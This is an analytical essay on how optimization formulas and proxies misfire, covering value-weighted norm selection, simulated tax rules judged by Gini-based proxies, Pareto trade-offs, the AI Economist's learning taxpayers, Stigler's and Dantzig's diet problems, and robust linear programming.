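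A norm counts as "excellent" here if it promotes a highly ranked value, even if only slightly. A later chapter of the thesis replaces the yes-or-no links with labels for degrees of promotion and demotion, which at least partly addresses the frequent-flyer problem.

### Do negative scores solve the problem?

The thesis also contains the additive method that the group published in 2023 with the litter rule. Serramia Amoros writes there that the method "favours quantity of norms over quality of norms".

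Negative scores help somewhat. Once a norm can demote a value, adding it to a set can lower the total, so the monotonicity lemma no longer holds. When Serramia and colleagues introduced such scores in 2018, they kept only the other half of the lemma, that replacing a norm with a better one improves the set.

This calculation applies such scores to the 2020 airport, with the same weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety. Free crossing scores 1 on free movement and -1 on safety, for a weighted total of 1. Each obligation scores 1 on safety and -d on free movement, for a weighted total of 1 - 2d. Three obligations together therefore beat free crossing whenever d is less than one third. If a check slows travellers only a little and d is 0.2, each obligation totals 0.6 and the three total 1.8, so the less preferred value wins again, by a larger ratio than before.

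The 2023 score therefore still has the flaw, but only for norms whose own totals are positive. The thesis offers a choice between a method that lets many small norms outweigh an important one and a method that never does.

A compromise would be to count each further norm for the same value less than the one before, so that splitting a rule would bring a smaller and smaller gain. If each norm counts half as much as the previous one, the three obligations of the older formula total 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and free crossing wins with 2. If each counts 80% as much, they total 2.44 and the obligations win. Someone would still have to choose the rate, and should base it on how much a second or third check adds.

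### A form for people who may cross freely

The five norms in the original 2017 list are free crossing, passport registration, a form for everyone, a form for locals and a form for visitors. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues describe free crossing as letting all passengers cross without any additional action. They declared it incompatible with passport registration and with the form for everyone, but not with the form for locals or the form for visitors.

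When values were the only criterion, the solver returned either free crossing plus a form for locals or free crossing plus a form for visitors. Each pair totals 3, and the team presents both as optimal. Under either pair, everyone may cross without doing anything, yet some people must fill in a form.

The conflict follows from norms already on the list, but to find such conflicts reliably, a program would have to compare whom each norm addresses. The 2017 constraints contain no such step. The simplest rule, passing each conflict with a general norm down to its special cases, works here but not always. For example, a norm that lets only visitors cross freely conflicts with a norm requiring a form from everyone, but not with one requiring a form from locals.

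The missing constraints also hid the counting problem. If we add them to the 2017 example, free crossing alone totals 2, and so does passport registration with either partial form. The society's preference for free movement then no longer determines which rules are chosen. In 2020, the team declared every conflict and added a security check, and free crossing was outscored.

The 2018 paper used the same five norms and again omitted the two constraints, but it changed the scores. Free crossing now fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and every obligation does the reverse. Adding a form to free crossing gains the weight of safety and loses the larger weight of free movement, so the total falls. Free crossing alone should therefore win, even without the two constraints. Serramia and colleagues nevertheless report free crossing with a partial form, which is correct under the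 2017 formula but not under theirs.

### The budget as a hidden weight

The 2017 paper also considers cost and *representation power*, the number of norms on the list that a norm stands for. The form for everyone stands for itself and the two partial forms, so it counts as 3. Each of the other norms counts as 1. With equal weight on representation and cost, and no weight on values, a non-empty set scores:

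0.5 × (representation / 5) + 0.5 × (1 - cost / budget)

The 5 is the combined representation of the norms that are not special cases of another norm. A separate constraint says that the cost may not exceed the budget. The form for everyone costs 5, while passport registration and each partial form cost 2. In one variant, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues price free crossing at 6, because an unchecked border might cause political trouble with neighbouring countries. Recomputing the scores for that variant gives:

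| Choice | Budget of 5 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Form for one group | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Form for everyone | 0.30 + 0 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |

Raising the budget from 5 to 10 changes the choice from a form for one group to a form for everyone, even though the authority could afford either form under both budgets. This happens because the formula divides cost by the budget, so each unit of cost lowers the score by 0.10 when the budget is 5 and by 0.05 when it is 10. The choice switches at a budget of 7.5.

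A richer authority should perhaps worry less about each euro, but it should set the weight of cost deliberately. Under this formula, an official who raises the spending limit as a precaution also reduces that weight, probably without noticing. A better formula would divide cost by a fixed amount and use the budget only as a constraint. An affordable option that loses under a small budget would then never win just because the budget grew.

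The recomputation also shows ties that the team does not mention. With a budget of 5, passport registration ties with the two partial forms at 0.40, but the paper lists only the partial forms. In another variant, free crossing costs nothing, and the team reports that the solver adds a partial form to it when the budget is 10. But free crossing scores 0.60 with or without the form, so the formula gives no reason to add it.

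The divisor for representation causes a similar problem, because it depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the budget is 10 and someone adds two unrelated proposals that cost 12 each and count as 1 each. The authority could never enact either one, but they raise the divisor from 5 to 7. The form for everyone now scores 0.464 and the form for one group scores 0.471, so the form for one group wins instead.

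The same kind of constant reversed the objective in a 2018 paper by Serramia and colleagues, which divides the value total by the sum of the totals of all candidate norms. This works as long as the sum is positive. In their airport example, free crossing totals the difference between the two weights and each of the four obligations totals minus that difference, so the sum is minus three times the difference. Dividing by a negative number reverses every comparison, so the formula as written gives its highest score to the worst permitted set, which is passport registration plus a form for one group. The team's timing experiments could not have exposed this because they set every promotion score to 1. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would prevent the reversal, although the constant would still change whenever someone added a norm to the list.

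## A simulated tax system: when a value is replaced by a proxy

The scores in the border example came from people who decided directly which values each norm promotes. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, instead compute scores by simulating a small society under a set of tax rules and measuring how equal and how fair it is at the end. This removes the need to guess how a norm will affect equality, but it requires a formula that measures equality. Montes and Sierra call such a formula a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. Their solver found rules that score above 0.9 out of 1, and one set of those rules leaves tax evaders among the richest people in the society.

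### Twelve numbers to choose

The society has 200 simulated people, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the 200 are evaders, who try to skip their tax at every step. Four norms govern what happens:

- *Tax:* each group pays a set fraction of its wealth into a common fund.
- *Redistribution:* the fund grows by 5%, and each group gets a set share of it, which its members split equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
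- *Detection:* the authority catches each evader with a set probability, which may not exceed 50% because enforcement is difficult.
- *Fine:* a caught evader pays the tax plus a set extra fraction, up to everything he has.

Choosing the rules therefore means choosing twelve numbers. The solver is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the high-scoring ones into new candidates and repeats. To score a candidate, it simulates the society 500 times for 10 steps and averages the results for the final state. The two formulas are:

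equality = 1 - 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who end in the poorest group) - 1

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. It is half the average gap between two people's wealth, divided by the average wealth, so it is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Without any rules, the society scores 0.34 on equality and -0.59 on fairness. The solver optimized each value separately:

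| | Equality rules | Fairness rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | -0.28 | 0.93 |

The search could stop as soon as a candidate scored above 0.9, so these solutions are good but not proven optimal. Very different numbers might score just as well.

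### What the fairness rules do to honest people

A fairness score of 0.93 means that about 96% of the evaders end up in the poorest group. The formula doesn't include the other 190 people. The table below, which is not in the paper, shows how the first step affects the average member of each group, assuming everyone pays.

| Group | Wealth before | Pays | Receives | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
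| Poorest | 10 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 12.8 |
| Second | 30 | 9.0 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| Middle | 50 | 18.5 | 60.6 | 92.1 |
| Fourth | 70 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 54.2 |
| Richest | 90 | 59.4 | 13.0 | 43.6 |

The middle group becomes the richest, and the richest group falls below the second-poorest. The program then ranks everyone again and repeats the process. The poorest group hardly moves, although at least 30 of its 40 members are honest, since there are only ten evaders in total. Montes and Sierra explain the tiny flow of money into that group as a way to stop poor evaders from getting richer. They do not discuss the honest members, who share the group's 2% of the fund.

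They did notice that these rules impoverish law-abiding citizens in general, most of whom end in the lower half of the original wealth range. But they mention this mainly to explain why the fairness rules also do fairly well on equality. Narrowing the spread of honest people's wealth lowers the Gini index, so a side effect that most people would count against the rules appears in the results as a rise in equality from 0.34 to 0.60. They conclude that pursuing fairness is "somewhat congruent with equality".

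The paper's explanation of how the rules work is also doubtful. It notes that detection and fines are similar to or lower than those under the equality rules, and suggests that the high taxes take money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders hide. But an undetected evader pays no tax, whatever the rate. High rates hurt him only when the authority catches him, because he then owes the tax as well as the fine. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 56% fine is a fraction of the evaded tax or of the evader's wealth, but either way, an evader caught in one of the top two groups loses everything before the fund is shared out. With a 45% chance of detection per step, the authority catches almost every evader at least once in ten steps, and the poorest group's small share of the fund then helps to keep him in that group.

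Montes and Sierra's own analysis fits this explanation. They compute each norm's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average gain in score from adding the norm, taken over every order in which the four norms could be added to an unregulated society. For fairness, the Shapley values are 0.46 for detection, 0.45 for redistribution, 0.42 for the fine and only 0.19 for the tax.

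If the fine is a fraction of wealth, a 100% fine would ruin a caught evader even with low taxes, and honest people in the top groups could keep most of their money. But the objective doesn't favor low taxes, because it doesn't penalize harm to honest people.

### Equality with rich evaders

The equality rules look much more sensible. Tax rates are similar across groups, so richer people pay more in absolute terms, and everyone gets a fairly even share back. The Gini index falls to about 0.025, so the average wealth gap between two people is 5% of the average wealth.

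However, an evader who escapes detection keeps all his wealth and still collects his share of the fund. Ten people out of 200 have little effect on the Gini index, so the solver can ignore them. Montes and Sierra noticed that some evaders finish well above the average law-abiding person, and write that this "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce". They also saw that their fairness formula does not measure this problem directly. The formula counts only evaders in the poorest group, so it treats an evader in the second-poorest group the same as one who is the richest person in the society. Their diagnosis is right, but their extended 2022 paper uses both formulas unchanged.

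Another limitation of the Gini index, which they do not discuss, is that it does not measure total wealth. If everyone's wealth fell by 90%, the index would not change, and a society in which everyone owned a single coin would get a perfect score. This causes no problem in the simulation because total wealth cannot fall. The authority returns everything it collects to the people with 5% added, while untaxed wealth doesn't grow, so higher taxes make the society richer.

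The flaw matters when people can choose how much to work. *The AI Economist* (2020), a study by researchers at the software company Salesforce and elsewhere, simulated such an economy and found that total redistribution produced perfect equality but very little income. The study's main objective therefore multiplies equality by productivity, the total income people earn.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, discuss a thought experiment in which a state optimizes its taxes only to reduce inequality. They think such a system is possible but would exclude other political values. They also see an advantage in making values explicit, because people can then debate them. The tax simulation supports both points, since its formulas leave out a great deal but are short enough for a reader to see what is missing.

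### Multiplying the two values

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) adds an objective that multiplies the two values' scores. Multiplying favours balanced scores. Scores of 0.95 and 0.1 have a slightly higher sum than two scores of 0.5 (1.05 compared with 1), but a lower product (0.095 compared with 0.25).

Scores here can be negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive. A society at -0.5 on both values would get 0.25, the same as one at 0.5 on both. Montes and Sierra saw this and added a special case:

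- if both scores are negative, combined = -(equality × fairness)
- otherwise, combined = equality × fairness

The special case fixes that problem, but when one score is negative and the other positive, raising the positive one still lowers the total. Suppose fairness is fixed at -0.5. Perfectly equal and perfectly unequal societies then both get a total of -0.5, and the highest total, 0, goes to a society with a Gini index of exactly 0.5.

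This didn't distort the final answer, since both scores are positive there. But the unregulated society has positive equality and negative fairness, so a change that makes it more equal without moving the evaders lowers its score. A simpler formula would multiply 1 minus the Gini index by the share of evaders in the poorest group. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so improving either could never lower the product.

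The 2022 paper also tries a second way to combine the values, which is to maximize whichever of the two average scores is lower.

| | Product rules | Minimum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9% |
| Detection | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 77% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.71 | 0.74 |
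| Fairness score | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Combined score (product) | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The two separate scores for the product rules multiply to 0.62, not 0.66, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Montes and Sierra find the product rules the hardest to interpret. They suggest that the higher fine punishes evaders without hurting equality too much, because it targets only them. They do not comment on the 79% tax rate for the second-poorest group, which is higher than the rate for the richest. That group gets back more than it pays, at least in the first step, but the rate also ensures that an evader caught there loses everything.

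Both sets of rules give the poorest group only 2% or 3% of the fund. Adding equality to the objective did not help this group, because the fairness score still rises when evaders stay in it, and the rules treat its honest members the same way as the evaders.

Under the minimum rules, the society splits into two wealth clusters, one below about 50 and one above, with all the evaders in the lower one. Montes and Sierra read this as a success for both values, since each cluster is narrow and the Gini index stays low. Someone who cares about equality might object to the division into two classes, which a single index cannot show.

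### Showing the trade-offs instead of choosing one

The product rules score 0.03 lower on equality than the minimum rules but 0.14 higher on fairness, so neither set is better on both values. A solution is *dominated* if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Undominated solutions form the *Pareto front*. Some methods compute many of these solutions and let people choose after seeing the trade-offs.

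One reason to do this is that a weighted sum, the formula used for most of the norm-selection methods so far, can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score as follows on two values:

- policy A: 10 and 0
- policy B: 0 and 10
- policy C: 4 and 4

If the first value has a weight of w and the second has a weight of 1 - w, policy A totals 10w, B totals 10 - 10w, and C always totals 4. The totals for A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. C therefore never has the highest total, although no policy dominates it, and a council that looked for options by trying every weight would never find it. If C scored 6 on both values, it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

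*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for such problems, calls compromises like C "unsupported" and traces the weighted-sum method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of how to lay out material in engineered structures, restates the condition under which the problem disappears. Roughly, every point on the front wins under some weights if any mixture of two achievable results is either achievable itself or worse than another achievable result.

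Norms that are either in force or not do not usually meet that condition. But sometimes a government can create the mixture itself. If it applied policy A half the time and policy B the other half, it would average 5 on each value and beat C, so it would be correct to skip C, as the weighted sum does. Alternating a tax code between two extremes every year would be a poor idea, though, partly because people would move their income into the years when they would be taxed less.

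A common alternative to the weighted sum measures how far each policy falls short of the best achievable score on each value, multiplies each shortfall by the value's weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. A and B each fall 10 short on one value, and C falls 6 short on both, so C wins when the weights are equal and keeps winning until one value has more than 62.5% of the weight. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives another example with three policies, in which weighted sums find two of them and a version of the shortfall method finds all three.

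The shortfall method has recently been used to improve the software that surrounds AI agents. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that the method's advantage over weighted sums matters only when the goals really conflict. In one of its tests, a single design was best on both goals. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar move in AI training more generally, from one overall reward to several.

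### A trade-off set for the tax model

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, apply the idea to the same tax model. They treat each value as a separate objective, use evolutionary algorithms to find a Pareto front, and let the 200 simulated citizens vote on which solution to adopt. They report a solution that scores 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality, and conclude that it improves on the 2021 results while serving both values at once.

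The printed numbers make this hard to accept. The paper requires the five shares of the fund to add up to 100%, but those of the winning solution add up to 276%. It also caps detection at 50%, but the solution catches 92% of evaders. The simulation may have rescaled the shares before using them, although the paper doesn't mention this. Rescaling would not explain the detection rate. Equality and fairness would be much easier to combine if the government could pay out nearly three times what it collected. So the result may be a better compromise, or it may come from the program's failure to enforce its constraints.

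The vote has a flaw too. Each citizen picks one norm at random to care about most and votes for the solution with the highest weighted total of the norms' numbers. This total leaves out equality and fairness. Under this formula, a citizen who cares most about taxes votes for the highest tax on his own group. In a larger version with five values, the poorest group's only value is a low tax rate for itself. The winning solution taxes that group at 71%, the highest of the five rates.

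A Pareto front can therefore show people what they would give up, but someone still has to choose from it, and automating that choice requires another objective. The front is also calculated from the proxies, so if no formula measures harm to honest people, none of the solutions on the front will have been chosen to avoid it.

### When taxpayers learn

In all these tax simulations, each person is fixed as an evader or an honest taxpayer, whatever the penalty or tax rate. Montes and Sierra made this choice to keep the example simple, but they expect the best rules to depend on how people make decisions.

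Under the fairness rules, an honest person keeps 28% of his wealth in the fourth group and 34% in the richest, before the fund is shared out. An evader in either group has a 55% chance of keeping everything, so he keeps 55% on average. Under the product rules, an evader keeps at least 69% on average, while honest people in the four upper groups keep between 21% and 44%. Someone thinking one step ahead therefore keeps more on average by evading, even though the rules were designed to punish evasion. Someone thinking further ahead might worry more about being stuck in the poorest group.

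If people did respond, the fairness formula would stop working. With 80 evaders, at most half could be in the poorest group, so fairness could not exceed 0. If the penalties worked so well that nobody evaded, the formula would divide by zero and give no score.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the Salesforce study, simulates an economy in which both the workers and the tax planner are learning programs. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible for as little work as possible. The planner sets income tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. In one set of experiments, its objective is equality multiplied by productivity.

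High earners learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years, which lowers the bill when the rate on high incomes is lower than the rate on middle incomes. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on the rest. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

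The planner's schedule still did well, because the planner was learning while the workers were gaming its taxes. With four workers, the schedule scored more than 12% higher on the combined objective than economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for optimal income tax. With ten workers, it scored 8.6% higher.

The learning workers also affected one another, which a model with fixed behaviour would not have shown. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither ever reached that bracket. The most skilled worker, who did reach it, bought less wood and stone from them.

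Past data can mislead a planner in the same way. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes react to taxes. A standard analysis of the simulated tax records put this value at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers.

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the taxpayers are language models with invented biographies, and the planner is also a language model. The society reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when the planner changed the taxes every 8 steps, and 90% when it waited 128 steps so that workers could adjust first. The runs with more frequent tax changes were also much shorter overall, which probably explains part of the difference.

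Harsher enforcement does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *A Game of Tax Evasion* (2018), simulated people can switch between paying, evading and doing some of both. Keeping taxes below the penalty for evasion reduced evasion. But beyond a point, larger penalties and better detection no longer reduced the number of evaders, and some full taxpayers began to evade part of the time.

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* tested one of its tax schedules on people recruited online, who played for real money in a simplified game that had no trading. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The players also blocked one another from the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

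## The cheapest diet: why solvers return extreme plans

The tax rules came from a search that stopped at the first answer above a threshold, so some of their oddities may be accidents of the search. In the diet problem, the goal is to find the cheapest food that meets a person's nutritional needs. A solver can find a plan that is provably the cheapest for the numbers in the problem, which rules out such accidents, but almost nobody would want to eat it.

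### Stigler's five foods

In "The Cost of Subsistence" (1945), the economist George Stigler took nine daily requirements from a 1943 report of the US National Research Council: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, and minimum amounts of calcium, iron and five vitamins. He had retail prices for 77 foods and looked for the cheapest combination that met all nine requirements. At August 1939 prices, he arrived at this diet for a year:

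| Food | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |
| Total | | $39.93 |

That is about a pound of flour and three quarters of a pound of dried beans a day.

Stigler knew of no direct method for finding the exact minimum. He shortened the list by removing foods that some mixture of others beat in every respect, and then experimented with what was left. Two years later, the mathematician George Dantzig devised the *simplex method* for *linear programming*, the class of problems whose objective and constraints use only sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the method on Stigler's data that autumn. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators took about 120 working days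 in total to find the true minimum of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure. The optimal diet includes beef liver and leaves out the evaporated milk.

Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's remark about the cheapest diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler left these out to separate the cost of nutrition from the cost of eating habits, and he noted that slightly more money would buy much more variety.

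### Why so few foods

Write xⱼ for the amount of food j, cⱼ for its price, aᵢⱼ for the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and bᵢ for the requirement. The diet problem is then:

minimize Σⱼ cⱼ · xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i

with every xⱼ ≥ 0

A constraint is *binding* for a plan if the plan meets it exactly. A plan is a *corner* if it is the only plan that meets all of its binding constraints exactly. If a linear program has a best plan and its allowed region has corners, at least one corner is a best plan.

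To see why, suppose the cheapest diet is not a corner. Then a person could make some small change, such as eating slightly more beans and slightly less flour, or the opposite change, without breaking a constraint. Costs are linear, so if one change raised the cost, the other would lower it. But the diet is already the cheapest, so neither can change the cost. The person can therefore keep going in one of the two directions until a food reaches zero or a nutrient falls to its minimum, which must happen because nobody can eat a negative amount of food. One more constraint is now binding, and the cost is the same. Repeating this leads to a corner.

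Corners contain few foods. With 77 foods, it takes at least 77 binding constraints to determine a plan. At most nine of these can be nutrient requirements, so at least 68 must be of the form "this food is zero". In general, a corner contains no more foods than there are binding requirements. The optimal diet has five foods, so it must meet at least five nutrient requirements exactly. With July 1975 prices and sixteen requirements, the cheapest diet has seven foods and meets exactly seven requirements with nothing to spare.

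The plan contains only five foods because of the problem's geometry, not because the objective rewards a short list. Someone who wanted variety would have to add it to the problem.

The simplex method searches by moving from one corner to a neighbouring one that costs no more. This matters because Stigler's problem has up to 460 billion possible corners, one for each way to pick 77 of its 86 constraints.

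### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. According to his 1990 essay "The Diet Problem", he decided to let a computer plan his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson objected that they solved such models for other people, not for themselves.

Dantzig kept the nutritional requirements, set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. He wanted to feel full rather than save money, so he maximized the total weight of the food minus the weight of its water. Each evening he told his wife Anne the menu the computer had produced. Each menu was odd but conceivable, apart from one item.

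| Run | The item | Fault in the formulation | Dantzig's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar's water content as zero | He took vinegar off the list of foods |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | Nothing limited salt | At most three cubes a day |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran a day | Nothing limited bran | An upper limit on bran |
| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | The new limit covered only bran | None, because Anne took over |

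The vinegar shows how well a solver finds errors in its data. Vinegar is almost all water, so its true score is close to zero, but the table listed it as solid food, and the first run picked it out from more than 500 entries. The calorie figure must have been wrong too. For 500 gallons to fit under 1,500 calories, the table must have listed vinegar at no more than 3 calories a gallon, and the real figure is around 700. The correct figure would have limited the plan to about two gallons. (Dantzig was writing almost forty years later, so the quantities may be approximate.) If the table had listed vinegar at zero calories and no other constraint had limited it, there would have been no best plan, because adding more vinegar would always have raised the score.

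The solver chose bouillon cubes without any error in the data. Salt contains no water and no calories, so it is close to an ideal food under Dantzig's objective. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and he credits that cap as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

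### Adding one constraint at a time

Dantzig's repairs follow a common pattern of running the solver, forbidding whatever is absurd in its plan, and running it again. Sometimes this ends in a good plan. A list of 500 foods needs at most 500 caps on quantity, so the solver must eventually stop prescribing absurd amounts of single foods. But it returns a particular good plan only after the constraints exclude every plan that scores higher, and there may be a great many of those.

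How much each constraint excludes depends on its wording. The cap on bran removed one plan but left a nearly identical one with molasses, since the two foods have similar nutrients. The cap on bouillon cubes likewise leaves every other salty food on the list available. A limit on salt, the actual problem with the diet, would have covered all the salty foods.

A plan also tends to include the full amount a cap allows. Dantzig chose three bouillon cubes a day as the most he should have, not as a recommendation, but the best plan will usually contain exactly three because more bouillon still improves the objective. If every food has a cap, a corner consists of foods at zero, foods at their caps and a few in between, no more than there are binding requirements, so whoever sets the caps determines most of the menu.

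The procedure also relies on someone noticing the fault. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake, but it is much harder to see that a diet lacks a nutrient that isn't among the requirements. Stigler wrote that the body needs about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, and his nine requirements included only two of the minerals. A diet could look no stranger than flour and beans, meet all nine requirements, and still slowly make someone ill.

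Dantzig never corrected the objective. Dry weight is a poor proxy for fullness because it counts almost nothing for soup or cucumbers, which are filling largely because of their water. Adding more caps on dense foods would not have fixed this. Anne Dantzig ended the experiment by using the good ideas from the computer's menus to plan her husband's meals herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

### When a tiny difference decides everything

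Suppose a city has a budget of 10 to divide between two programmes. The first scores 1.00 per unit of money and the second scores 1.01. The budget is the only binding requirement, so each corner plan funds only one programme, and the solver gives all 10 to the second. If a new estimate lowers the second score to 0.99, the solver gives all 10 to the first.

The best plan therefore stays exactly the same over a range of scores and then changes abruptly, as the choice between the two litter duties did when civility's weight passed 5. An official who tests a few small changes to the scores and sees no effect may not have changed them enough to switch the plan.

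The plan can change a lot with little effect on the total. In the original example, the second programme alone totals 10.1, an even split totals 10.05 and the first programme alone totals 10. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the solver's choice can be at most 0.2 worse than the true best. So switching plans by mistake does little harm when the scores include everything that matters, but it can do more when the plans differ in some way that the scores omit. If the first programme runs shelters and the second runs clinics, closing every shelter for a gain of 1% is probably a bad decision.

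The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that the tenth unit of money does as much good as the first. If each programme's benefit instead grew with the square root of its funding, the best split would be 4.95 units for the first programme and 5.05 for the second. The same change of 0.02 would then move 0.10 units instead of all ten.

### Norms are already corners

A norm is either in force or not, so no selection of norms lies between two others. Every selection is therefore a corner, and the limit on the number of items no longer applies. Without constraints, the solver selects every norm with a positive total, however many there are.

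The jumps remain. If a city decides that a 1% difference is too small to matter, it can split a budget, but it can't enact half of each of two incompatible norms.

Any permitted selection of norms can be made optimal by giving each norm in it a total score of 1 and every other norm a total score of -1. Someone who can set the scores freely can therefore get any result the constraints allow, and can truthfully report that the solver found it to be optimal.

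Participatory budgets fall between the two cases. If a city could fund fractions of projects under a single spending limit, a corner would contain at most one partly funded project. The rest would get full funding or none, depending on their scores per euro, so a project just below the cutoff would get nothing even if its score per euro were only 1% lower than that of the project above it.

### Small errors in the constraints

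Errors in an objective's coefficients may make the plan slightly worse, but errors in a constraint's coefficients can produce a plan that doesn't work. A corner meets its binding constraints with no margin, so if the errors are equally likely to go either way, each of those constraints has about an even chance of failing in practice. Food data can easily contain sizable errors. Stigler pointed out that Ontario apples contain four times as much vitamin C as the same weight of Jonathan apples.

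Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how serious this is on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They solved each problem as written, then randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by up to 0.01% and checked whether the optimal plan still met the constraints. They left simple fractions and the coefficients of exact equations alone, since these probably describe the structure of a problem. In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan missed at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. Their survey *Robust optimization* (2002) also describes this procedure.

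One of their examples shows how an error of one part in ten thousand can do this. A constraint in a problem called PILOT4 has coefficients such as -8.598819 and requires a total of at least 23.387405. In the worst case, errors of 0.01% make the optimal plan miss this requirement by 450%, or about 105 units. A shortfall that large is possible only if the absolute values of the terms in the sum add up to at least a million. The plan therefore depends on huge positive and negative terms cancelling almost exactly, which would not happen in a real factory.

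The plans for the other 77 problems did not fail this badly, so most optimal plans in the collection held up reasonably well under errors of this size. But a solver reports "optimal" in both cases, so the user can't tell from that word whether a plan would fail badly under such errors.

### The price of a margin

*Robust optimization* looks for the best plan among those that meet every constraint for a whole range of possible data. Suppose a constraint requires Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ to be at least b, and each coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by up to δⱼ. The robust version is:

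Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ - Σⱼ δⱼ · |xⱼ| ≥ b

For a diet, this means counting every food at its lowest plausible nutrient content. The problem is still a linear program, so it is about as easy to solve as before.

This version assumes that every error goes the wrong way at once, which is unlikely when there are many independent errors. A less cautious version takes δⱼ as the standard deviation of each error:

Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ - Ω · √(Σⱼ δⱼ² · xⱼ²) ≥ b

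The number Ω (omega) sets the level of safety. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an Ω of 5.24 keeps the chance of breaking the constraint below one in a million.

On the NETLIB problems, protecting the fragile plans against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. The loss was larger in another example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an antenna made of 40 rings and meant to pick up as little signal as possible from unwanted directions. With every ring set exactly, the ordinary optimum reached a level of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the robust design with the square root and 0.110 for the worst-case one. But nobody could build an antenna that exactly, and when each ring's setting was off by up to 0.1%, the ordinary optimum's level rose to between 97 and 536, while the robust designs' levels barely changed.

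The two formulas also differ in whether they produce extreme plans. In the budget example, suppose each programme's score is uncertain by 0.1. The worst-case version lowers the scores to 0.90 and 0.91, and the solver still gives everything to the second programme. The square-root version with an Ω of 1 gives about 4.65 to the first and 5.35 to the second, because independent errors partly cancel when the money is spread out. If the second score then falls by 0.02, the two amounts swap, so only 0.7 out of the total of 10 moves.

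Neither version would have kept vinegar out of Dantzig's diet, because its water content was listed as zero, and a margin of 0.01% or even 50% of zero is still zero. Robust optimization protects only against errors the modeler has allowed for, in constraints the modeler has written, so it also couldn't have supplied the missing limit on salt.

### When a language model writes the program

Dantzig wrote his own formulation and could recognize his mistakes from the diets it produced. Language models can now turn a plain-language description into an objective, constraints and solver code, and the person who asked may never read any of them. Several studies have measured how often the solution is correct for the problem as formulated, but the formulation doesn't match what the person described.

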